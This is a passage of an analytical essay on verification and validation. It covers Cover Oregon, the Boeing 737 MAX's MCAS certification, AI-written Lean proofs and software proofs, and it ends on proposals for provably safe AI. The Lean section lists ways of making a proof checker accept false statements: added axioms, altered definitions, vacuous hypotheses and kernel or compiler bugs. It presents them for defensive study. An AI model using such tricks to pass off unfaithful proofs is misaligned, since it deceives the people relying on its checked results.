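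Instead of launching its own system on 1 October, Oregon could have run its exchange on the federal platform, as Idaho and New Mexico did from the start. Oregonians would still have had some trouble, since HealthCare.gov had serious problems that autumn, but the state would have avoided much of the cost of a system it never fully used.

### Would better checking have helped?

An AI reviewer that produced the same findings overnight, at a hundredth of the price, would mostly not have helped, because it would have sent them to the same people. Maximus identified the main problems 23 months before the opening, and more evidence arrived in the spring of 2013. KATU describes tests before the handover to Cover Oregon in which the Health Authority's team could not get all the way through the system. King said that a software assessment by one of Cover Oregon's architects in May gave him his "first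 true awareness" of trouble with development, but the opening date did not change.

The test of 28 September is the best evidence on the other side. Its visible failure prompted action at once, after two years of reports had failed to, and a similar test in July would have left time to prepare for paper applications. However, late software held up the testing, not slow testers. Quicker reporting might have helped a little, since Maximus's audit for July came out in September.

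The project had no advance agreement about which result on which day would trigger a fallback, and no person with the authority to apply such an agreement. It came close only with the connection to the state's Medicaid system, for which Cover Oregon set formal trigger points and had a manual substitute when the connection was not ready. Cover Oregon had no such plan for the website as a whole. CMS asked for triggers and dates in June 2013. In August, Cummings (2013), an IT analyst for the legislature, wrote to Cover Oregon that he had seen no fallback plans and that nearly 20 percent of the software work was not yet complete and tested.

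First Data recommended giving a state office the power to stop troubled projects. It also described House Bill 4122, which would require senior officials to act on an outside reviewer's findings. That requirement may matter more than the power to stop projects, because CMS had that power and passed everyone.

Cover Oregon, the Health Authority and Deloitte shared the first of the five validation tasks, finding out what people needed, and finished it too late. Maximus and the state's oversight staff tried to compare the specification with those needs and correctly reported that there was no settled specification. Maximus, Cummings and CMS challenged assumptions about the world outside the software, chiefly that Oracle would deliver on time and that any outage would be short, but managers kept those assumptions. Cover Oregon's testers judged the system as far as they could, and its managers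 saw the system for themselves on 28 September. CMS accepted the system conditionally in September 2013, King withdrew acceptance about two weeks later, and the board made the refusal final in April 2014.

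## Boeing's 737 MAX and the untested assumption about pilots

Oregon's outside reviewers reported what was wrong, but nobody had to act on it. Most of the people who checked the 737 MAX worked for Boeing. Some of them noticed the weakness that later contributed to two crashes, but there is no evidence that they told the regulator.

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of an airliner it had first certified in 1967. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 aboard. In each crash, one faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

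### How MCAS worked and how it grew

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), the new engines tended to lift the nose further, bringing the aircraft closer to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.

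*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how MCAS worked. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. They could stop or reverse it with the trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabilizer. But if the measured angle of attack was still too high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one.

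Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and a version already flew on a military tanker. Then flight tests showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer farther at low speed.

Boeing's safety assessment did not keep up with changes to MCAS. Revision C of the MCAS requirements covered only high speeds, Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. At the FAA's request, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from ten aviation authorities and NASA, reviewed the certification. It found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need for a new analysis. According to the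 NTSB's slightly more favorable account, pilots reassessed the hazard in a motion simulator after the 2016 change, and Boeing kept the same rating.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the managers who approved the redesign. He later told congressional investigators that he had not known at the time that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly, and that he had relied on the program's engineers. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) includes his account. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

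### Four seconds

Aircraft manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest grade. That rating depended on four assumptions about pilots, which Boeing used for all its models:

- They would readily recognize the fault and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
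- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

Boeing assumed that airline pilots would respond "immediately", which it took to mean within four seconds. The figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who had to wait before correcting a fault they were testing, often one second to recognize it and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move 0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees, which a pilot should easily overcome. On Lion Air 610, the first activation lasted 10 seconds.

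The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's figures. The three-second figure dates back decades, to when crews constantly watched the autopilot. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected. But a manufacturer had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

Boeing tested pilots' responses to an MCAS fault in a simulator by moving the stabilizer directly, as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause this. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and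 altitudes. The Ethiopian crew also got a general "Master Caution" alert. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not evaluated how all of these together might affect pilots' judgment about what to do first.

Boeing also had a warning from its own tests in November 2012, when a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It was a good reason to test airline crews, although one slow response by one pilot, years before the redesign, does not prove much about them.

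### What the crews did

The flight recorders show what happened on three flights with a faulty sensor. The first was the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, flown by a different crew.

| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the day before the crash | About 20 degrees | Countered several activations, then switched off the stabilizer's electric motor on the advice of a third pilot in the cockpit | Landed in Jakarta |
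| Lion Air 610 | About 20 degrees | Countered more than 20 activations, the last few only partly | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | About 59 degrees | Partly countered the first activation and fully countered the second, switched off the motor, then apparently switched it on again | Crashed |

These crews kept moving the stabilizer back, but none recognized the fault at the first activation and went straight to the runaway stabilizer procedure, as Boeing had assumed they would. Boeing had also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would bring the aircraft fully back into trim each time.

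The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was still out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. With the motor off, they could correct the trim only by turning a wheel by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that the wheel gets harder to turn at high speed and when the aircraft is far out of trim. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce those forces.

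An airliner's design has to allow for poor maintenance and incomplete logbooks because both occur in service, even if they contributed to the crashes. Some people blamed the airlines. The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight did not record that he had switched off the motor, so the next crew never learned of it. Investigators also rejected photographs that were supposed to document the sensor's repair, because they showed a different aircraft. However, the captain of flight 610 had more than 5,100 hours on 737s. The NTSB said its recommendations did not analyze the pilots' actions, which it left to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

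### The manufacturer's employees as the regulator's checkers

The FAA has delegated certification work to industry for more than 50 years. Under the current program, which it set up in 2005, the FAA authorizes a company to do the work, and selected employees of that company decide on the FAA's behalf whether the design meets the rules. During the MAX's certification, these employees were called authorized representatives. This arrangement is close to the internal form of IV&V.

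In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took these figures from the Department of Transportation's Inspector General. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives an initial share of about 40 percent, but it counted certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that it met the rules. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents and later delegated them to Boeing.

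The case for delegation is strong. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and covered five families of airliner. Boeing had about 1,500 people doing delegated work, who knew the aircraft far better than any outsider could. Regulators in most other countries delegate too. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on more than 10 million flights a year. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, so the final share on the MAX was not exceptional. The review team said that extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved.

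The team did find it unusual that the FAA let Boeing accept its own certification plans. I think this matters more than the percentages, because whoever accepts the plan decides what the checkers will look for.

### What the FAA's staff knew about MCAS

Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information had gone in fragments to groups that were not talking to each other. FAA engineers could not have learned from the certification documents which sensor readings MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing delivered only a summary of its hazard assessment, which left out the important assumptions and came too late for the FAA to influence the design.

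Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

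In March 2016, hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, although Boeing was relying on them to counter it if it failed.

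### Compliance and its limits

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules, and in large part it had. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that they had correctly applied the rule for certifying the MAX as a modified 737 instead of a new aircraft. But that rule covered only the parts that had changed and the parts that a change affected. It did not cover the angle-of-attack sensors, because they had not changed and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS.

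The team was less sure about some other requirements. Boeing never assessed MCAS against a rule on designing equipment around the crew's needs, and some of its stall tests may not have met the relevant standard. In another test Boeing assumed that the stabilizer would move for three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second, although MCAS could move it at 0.27. So the MAX is not a clear example of a system that passed verification and failed validation. Still, better verification alone would probably not have been enough, because the four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance.

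W, in the terms of the first section, included the assumptions that the sensor was right and that, if it was wrong, an ordinary crew would recognize and counter the fault in time. Nobody tested the second assumption with airline crews facing all the alerts at once. Boeing's test pilots and the FAA's evaluation pilots were not representative of the people who would fly the MAX. Because Boeing assumed a quick response, it gave the failure a lower rating, which meant that the design needed less protection.

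Boeing's failure analysis had a similar gap. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave a false reading. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore missed the case of a single false reading, which occurred on both accident flights.

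### The people who noticed

Boeing's employees were in the best position to notice, and several did. In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016 a representative raised another concern about faulty readings after a test flight, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, dismissed it. An engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety problem. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and gradually end up with the plane badly out of trim.

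At least four authorized representatives also knew about the 10-second response. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not require them to. Boeing's procedures discouraged direct contact with the FAA by requiring representatives to try to settle problems inside the company first. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

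The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, because FAA specialists would have questioned the new way of using the stabilizer. That seems right for the hardware. I am less certain that the FAA would have caught the untested assumption about pilots if it had kept the work, because it had very few specialists in human factors (how people interact with equipment) and had itself published the reaction times.

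### Changes since the crashes

The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the pilots had not responded as the manufacturer and the regulator expected, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The board wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and the FAA to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The multinational team asked for reaction times based on evidence for each type of failure, and for training evaluations with ordinary airline crews of varying experience. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA listed the single sensor and the repeated activations as the first two safety issues it addressed (FAA, 2021).

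Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law still lets the FAA delegate findings of compliance, but the FAA itself must now do the check that failed on the MAX. It must review and validate the assumptions about human factors for design features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic before it delegates those findings, except for routine tasks. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA also approves the individual manufacturer employees who act for it, and manufacturers may not stop them from talking to the FAA.

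In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years. That September it allowed Boeing to resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. The FAA had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, so issuing them is closer to verification than to deciding whether the design suits its pilots.

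### Handing the same checks to AI

An AI reviewer with all of Boeing's files could plausibly have found much of this, including that the safety analysis stopped at Revision C and that a 10-second test result contradicted a four-second assumption. A language model can work through scattered documents more easily than an office of 24 engineers can. But the FAA did not have those files, and reading faster would not have given it access to them.

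An AI reviewer given only the official documents might well have accepted the four-second assumption, because the guidance supported it. It might also have known of the NASA study, which was public, and questioned the assumption. Somebody would still have had to test it by timing airline crews in a simulator with the stick shaker going. Simulated pilots could not replace that test until somebody had compared them with real ones.

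The shortage of staff applies least to AI reviewers, because they can make extra checking cheap, which weakens one of the main arguments for relying on the manufacturer. An AI reviewer also has no career to protect. However, a developer that runs its own AI reviewer chooses its instructions, decides which documents it sees and can ignore its findings. Boeing's survey of its representatives reached Congress through a whistleblower, and somebody would have to give an AI reviewer a comparable way to reach the regulator.

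On the MAX, Boeing and its airline customers worked out what people needed, and gave great weight to avoiding simulator training. Boeing's authorized representatives did most of the comparison of the design with the rules and those needs, while FAA engineers saw only part of it. Boeing's test pilots partly checked the assumption about how pilots would respond, but nobody checked it with ordinary crews. Airline crews were the first to experience the failure in service, and accident investigators then judged what it meant. The FAA accepted the aircraft in March 2017 and withdrew that acceptance on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had grounded it.

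## Mathematical and software proofs written by AI

Machines now do most of the checking in mathematics and some kinds of software, whereas people did nearly all of it on Mars Polar Lander, Cover Oregon and the 737 MAX. AI systems write proofs that can run to millions of lines, and a proof checker verifies every step. No other kind of verification is as strict, so people are left mostly with validation, which means deciding whether the statement being proved is the one somebody meant.

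### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians and says he uses it mainly for Mathlib, Lean's large library of formally verified mathematics.

A Lean theorem has two parts, a statement and a proof. The proof can come from a person, a search program or a language model. Lean translates the proof into a long expression in a simple core language, where each step must apply one of a few fixed rules to something already established. A small program called the kernel checks this expression and accepts the theorem only if every step follows and the whole expression proves the statement.

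The computer scientist Adam Chlipala explains in his textbook *Certified Programming with Dependent Types* (2013) that this design lets anyone who wants to believe a theorem trust only the kernel and ignore how the proof was found, however complicated or unreliable the search. That suits language models well. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again.

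The kernel has no information about what the author meant. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but "not whether it is the intended statement". Statement faithfulness is whether a formal statement means the same thing as the informal claim it stands for.

### Proving that two and two make five

Lean accepts all of the following:

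```
def plus (a b : Nat) : Nat := a + b + 1
theorem altered : plus 2 2 = 5 := rfl

theorem vacuous (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)

axiom bad : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem added : 2 + 2 = 5 := bad
```

The theorem `altered` is true, but `plus` is not addition, because its definition adds an extra 1. The theorem `vacuous` is that 2 + 2 = 5 if some natural number is less than zero. No natural number is, so the theorem is true whatever 2 + 2 equals. The proof of the last theorem uses an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and the axiom is the false claim itself.

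An added axiom is easy to catch because the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard ones. The altered definition is harder to catch because it breaks none of Lean's rules. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, a page on a personal website, reports the results of running several such tricks through Lean's tools and a second kernel written in another language. The table gives those results, plus a last row for the vacuous hypothesis above.

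| Flaw | What catches it |
|---|---|
| An added axiom | The axiom report |
| A placeholder where the proof should be | A warning and the axiom report |
| A setting that skips the kernel | Running the stored proof through a kernel again |
| An altered definition | Reading the definition |
| A number system containing only 0, so that "2 + 2" and "5" are both 0 | Reading the statement |
| A vacuous hypothesis | Reading the statement, or a tool that manages to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses |

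Tools can therefore catch most attempts to cheat on the proof, but catching a wrong statement usually takes a reader. Contradictory hypotheses are a partial exception, because tools can detect some of them. Some developers of AI provers already filter them out of their training data, according to *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), though hypotheses that pass the filter may still be contradictory.

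The checker can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. One of Lean's functions for cutting up text gave different results depending on whether Lean evaluated its logical definition or ran the compiled version. This discrepancy was enough to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's editor showed the usual check marks, but the axiom report listed an extra axiom, indicating that the proof relied on the compiler.

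A fault in the kernel itself is more serious. The Lean (2026) release notes for 28 July describe one, since fixed, that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted. A second kernel, nanoda, did not have this bug, but it had another that an attacker could have exploited in the same proof. Checking a proof with several independently written kernels makes such an attack much harder, for the same reason that the National Academies committee wanted NASA's checkers to have their own tools.

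### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). A month later, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advised readers on how to treat the Lean code that came with many of the manuscripts. The Xena Project is the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean.

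The post poses four questions, in this order.

A Lean statement can compile without matching the informal statement it is meant to express. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still looks right and compiles, although no proof of it would compile. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot the mistake at once.

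Other statements take far more reading to check. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom Math had its AI agents prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

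He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a mistaken definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would not have accepted a proof. But the proof can't rule out a definition that is too broad, which would put extra groups on the list and leave the theorem true but weaker than mathematicians wanted.

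**Does the code compile?** Checking this can require powerful hardware. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled.

**Does the code prove the theorem as stated?** The reader looks for placeholders, extra axioms and similar tricks. Lean's manual recommends a tool called `comparator` for any proof that might be deceptive, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. Someone writes the statement in a trusted file, and the tool checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. Rute (2025) reports that another Lean user wanted a standalone file for each open problem, so that anyone could see whether a supposed solution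 had changed the statement. With either approach, a person has to read the statement only once, however many proofs are submitted.

**Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?** Other kernels can check this.

When the post appeared on 12 November, nobody had systematically asked these questions about OpenAI's release. Buzzard had no reason to think any of the results would fail.

According to the post, about 45 percent of the 722 papers, or roughly 325, came with some Lean code. The post also mentions 290 theorems with Lean code. The two totals may differ because several manuscripts can concern one result, or because the percentage is approximate. For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. By the second count, then, a machine has checked the main theorem of at most about 252 papers, and neither total is a count of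 such papers.

Paper 194 is only partly checked in Lean. It presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, without the restrictions that earlier partial results needed, but the theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that "already an impressive achievement", and there is no reason to doubt the corollary. To know whether the full conjecture is true, however, a reader still has to follow the argument in prose. A mathematician posting on Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), believed that the paper on the homotopy hypothesis had the same gap.

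OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it released the papers while some of the formalization was unfinished. The 38 are therefore not errors, and they would mislead only a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "checked in Lean", which is an easy mistake to make with 722 papers to read.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions on a smaller scale. AI models write this website, and 26 Lean files support its mathematical claims. All 26 files passed in all six kernels tried. AI agents then compared the web pages with the formal statements and found 13 places where a page claimed more than its file proved, with 20 other discrepancies left for later. In most cases, the file proved an exact result about its own definition, but the page described the real thing that the definition was supposed to represent.

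In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven mathematicians and Lean developers worry about people formalizing too quickly (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They welcome a large, coordinated effort but say that a badly done one would probably cause lasting damage. Later proofs build on earlier definitions, so a wrong definition in a widely used library would affect theorems whose own statements look sound.

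### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Software proofs raise the same question about the statement, with the added complication that programs run on physical machines. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects.

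The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watches for crashes. For each test, a programmer writes an entry point, a short program that passes the input to some part of the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into formal specifications. Claude wrote proofs, and another proof assistant, Rocq, checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).

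A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs, while the proof covers every one up to the limit. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the work took about 180 million lines of proof. It also says Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

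So who decided what to prove? In effect, the people who had written the fuzz tests, mostly for a different purpose. Anthropic and Theorem decided to reuse those tests and set the conditions. This was a sensible choice, because nobody wants a library to crash, and it avoided having to ask 123 groups of maintainers what their software was for. It also limits what the proofs mean:

- They cover the 239 entry points, and a library may have many other functions.
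- They cover a single-threaded program on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. Most computers use other kinds of processor.
- Unless a test's author had written an assertion about the output, the output can be wrong. An image library that turned every photograph upside down could pass.

The last limit matters most for validation. Anthropic's researchers took up the problem about six weeks later in *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Logic bugs break implicit rules about how software should behave, and they seldom cause failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. So AI can look for logic bugs without a written specification, but it produces a list of suspected bugs, which is much weaker than a proof.

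Sometimes a better specification already exists. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to the published standard for its data format. The engineers who wrote that standard decades earlier had already worked out what users needed.

Google DeepMind kept people more closely involved when its agents verified Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes specifications under human guidance and a separate team of agents that writes the proofs. Lean's kernel has to check each proof against the approved specification. The verified properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines that people have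 to trust. That is only 0.4 percent as many, but it is still a lot of difficult material to read.

### What people still have to trust

Those 26,000 lines contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. Both belong to what engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that could be wrong without the proof failing. In discussing proofs about a system called SP1, the Ethereum Foundation lists other parts of the trusted base, including the tools that translate the program into the proof assistant's language, "the theorem statements themselves", and any axioms or hypotheses.

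Chlipala and his colleagues have tried to make the trusted base as small as possible. *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter, Choi, Wood and Chlipala, 2021) covers a small networked device that switches a light on and off, and proves its application, drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor correct together. Nobody has to trust the description of the processor's instructions, because the software and hardware proofs both use it, and an error in it would have prevented them from being combined. People still have to trust the descriptions of how the device should respond to its inputs and how its circuits behave. No further proof can remove that need, because there is nothing beyond those descriptions to connect them to.

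The proofs for the 123 libraries don't cover the hardware, so their processor model is still in the trusted base. Mistakes in a trusted base do happen. A post on kirancodes.me describes how Claude ran more than 105 million fuzz tests overnight on a verified compression library written in Lean. It found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs. The proofs relied on the runtime being correct. Claude also found a way to crash the program in a part that had no specification. Neither result contradicted a theorem. The runtime error corresponds to a worn brake on Jackson's lift, and the crash to a requirement that nobody wrote down.

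Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a more encouraging case, in which the company used Claude to verify the mathematics of VEIL, a cryptographic system. A mistake in the trusted base had made one theorem weaker than the claim in the company's paper. Claude could have exploited this mistake, but it proved the stronger version internally. The staff found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the formal statements easier to review. They concluded that how the statements are presented matters much more than they had expected.

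Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but the cases above support it. *PDD Kit* (GitHub Next, 2026), a prototype from GitHub and Microsoft, divides the work on the same principle. A team reviews and approves what the software should do, an agent writes the code, and a proof replaces most of the line-by-line review.

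### Can AI check whether a statement is faithful?

People may become the bottleneck if they have to read the formal statements. So researchers have tested how well language models translate informal mathematics into formal statements, and whether other models can catch bad translations.

Human experts can get the meaning wrong when they write formal statements, so an AI reviewer doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. *ReForm* (Chen et al., 2025) reports errors of meaning in up to 38.5 percent of the formal statements written by human experts, based on expert annotation of 859 items.

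*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) measured how often the statements proved by AI were unfaithful to the original problems. Three translation models turned contest problems into Lean, and two small provers tried to prove the resulting statements. Overall, 8 to 12 percent of the proved statements were unfaithful. The share was much higher for some of the hard contests, reaching 87.5 percent in the worst case for the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students.

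Selection probably explains that figure. When a weak prover solves a hard problem, the likeliest reason is that the translator accidentally made it easy. On an easier set of problems, the larger prover proved 46 percent of the statements, and 4.4 percent of all the statements were both proved and unfaithful. On the 2025 examination, it proved only 9.3 percent, and 8.1 percent were both proved and unfaithful. That is less than twice the rate on the easier set, but the prover could hardly solve any of the examination problems as intended. The percentages are consistent with seven unfaithful statements out of eight proved, so the exact figure is imprecise. A stronger prover would solve more of the real problems, and the unfaithful share of proved statements would fall even if the translator were no better.

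AI judges, language models that grade the translations, can catch some of these errors. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a typical set-up. The judge sees the informal statement, the Lean code and whether the code compiles. It grades the translation from 0 to 10, and only a 9 or 10 counts as faithful. It is instructed to be "NOT PICKY". Someone chose the threshold and that instruction, and both affect the error rate.

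In *FormalMATH*, Yu and colleagues (2025) had several language models judge AI translations before human experts reviewed them, and the experts kept about 72 percent of the translations the models had approved. Those models date from early 2025, and current ones are much better at mathematics, so the figure is a poor guide to how well AI judges perform now. But newer AI translators also make different mistakes, and *Beyond Compilation* (2026) cites a finding that judges trained on the output of older translators are less accurate on that of newer ones.

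It also cites a method for correcting a judge's bias. Suppose people label a sample of statements, which shows that the judge passes a share *s* of the faithful ones and a share *e* of the unfaithful ones. If the judge passes a share *p* of a new batch, and *f* is the share that is really faithful, then

p = s·f + e·(1 − f), so f = (p − e) / (s − e)

As a hypothetical example, suppose the judge passes 98 percent of faithful statements, 40 percent of unfaithful ones and 90 percent of the new batch. Then f, the share of the batch that is faithful, is 0.50 / 0.58, or about 86 percent. About 6 percent of the statements that passed would still be wrong, and the formula doesn't show which ones. An accurate average may be enough for a benchmark, but someone relying on a particular theorem needs to know whether that theorem was stated faithfully.

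The other approach is to have software try to prove, without a judge, that the AI's formal statement is equivalent to one an expert has already written. But a new theorem has no expert version to compare with, and if one existed, the AI's translation would be unnecessary.

Some questions about faithfulness can't be answered from the text. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* tests judges on individual parts of a statement, including parts whose meaning the source material leaves open. A judge should recognize that these are open, because confidently picking one reading means making up an intention for the author. The best available division of labor may be for an AI judge to compare every phrase and send the doubtful ones to the author, who knows the answer. This is easy for Taylor and the mathematicians he advises, who use AI to formalize their own papers. It would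 be much harder for OpenAI's manuscripts, whose author was a model.

### Proving AI systems safe

The most ambitious plan for AI-written proofs is to apply them to AI itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2024) sets out this plan. Its co-authors include Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who wrote in 2016 that nobody can verify a specification.

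The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or at least a quantitative bound on the probability of harm. People can audit the proof without understanding the AI system, just as Lean's kernel can check a proof regardless of how a model found it. In the W, S, R scheme of the first section, the world model is W and the safety specification is R.

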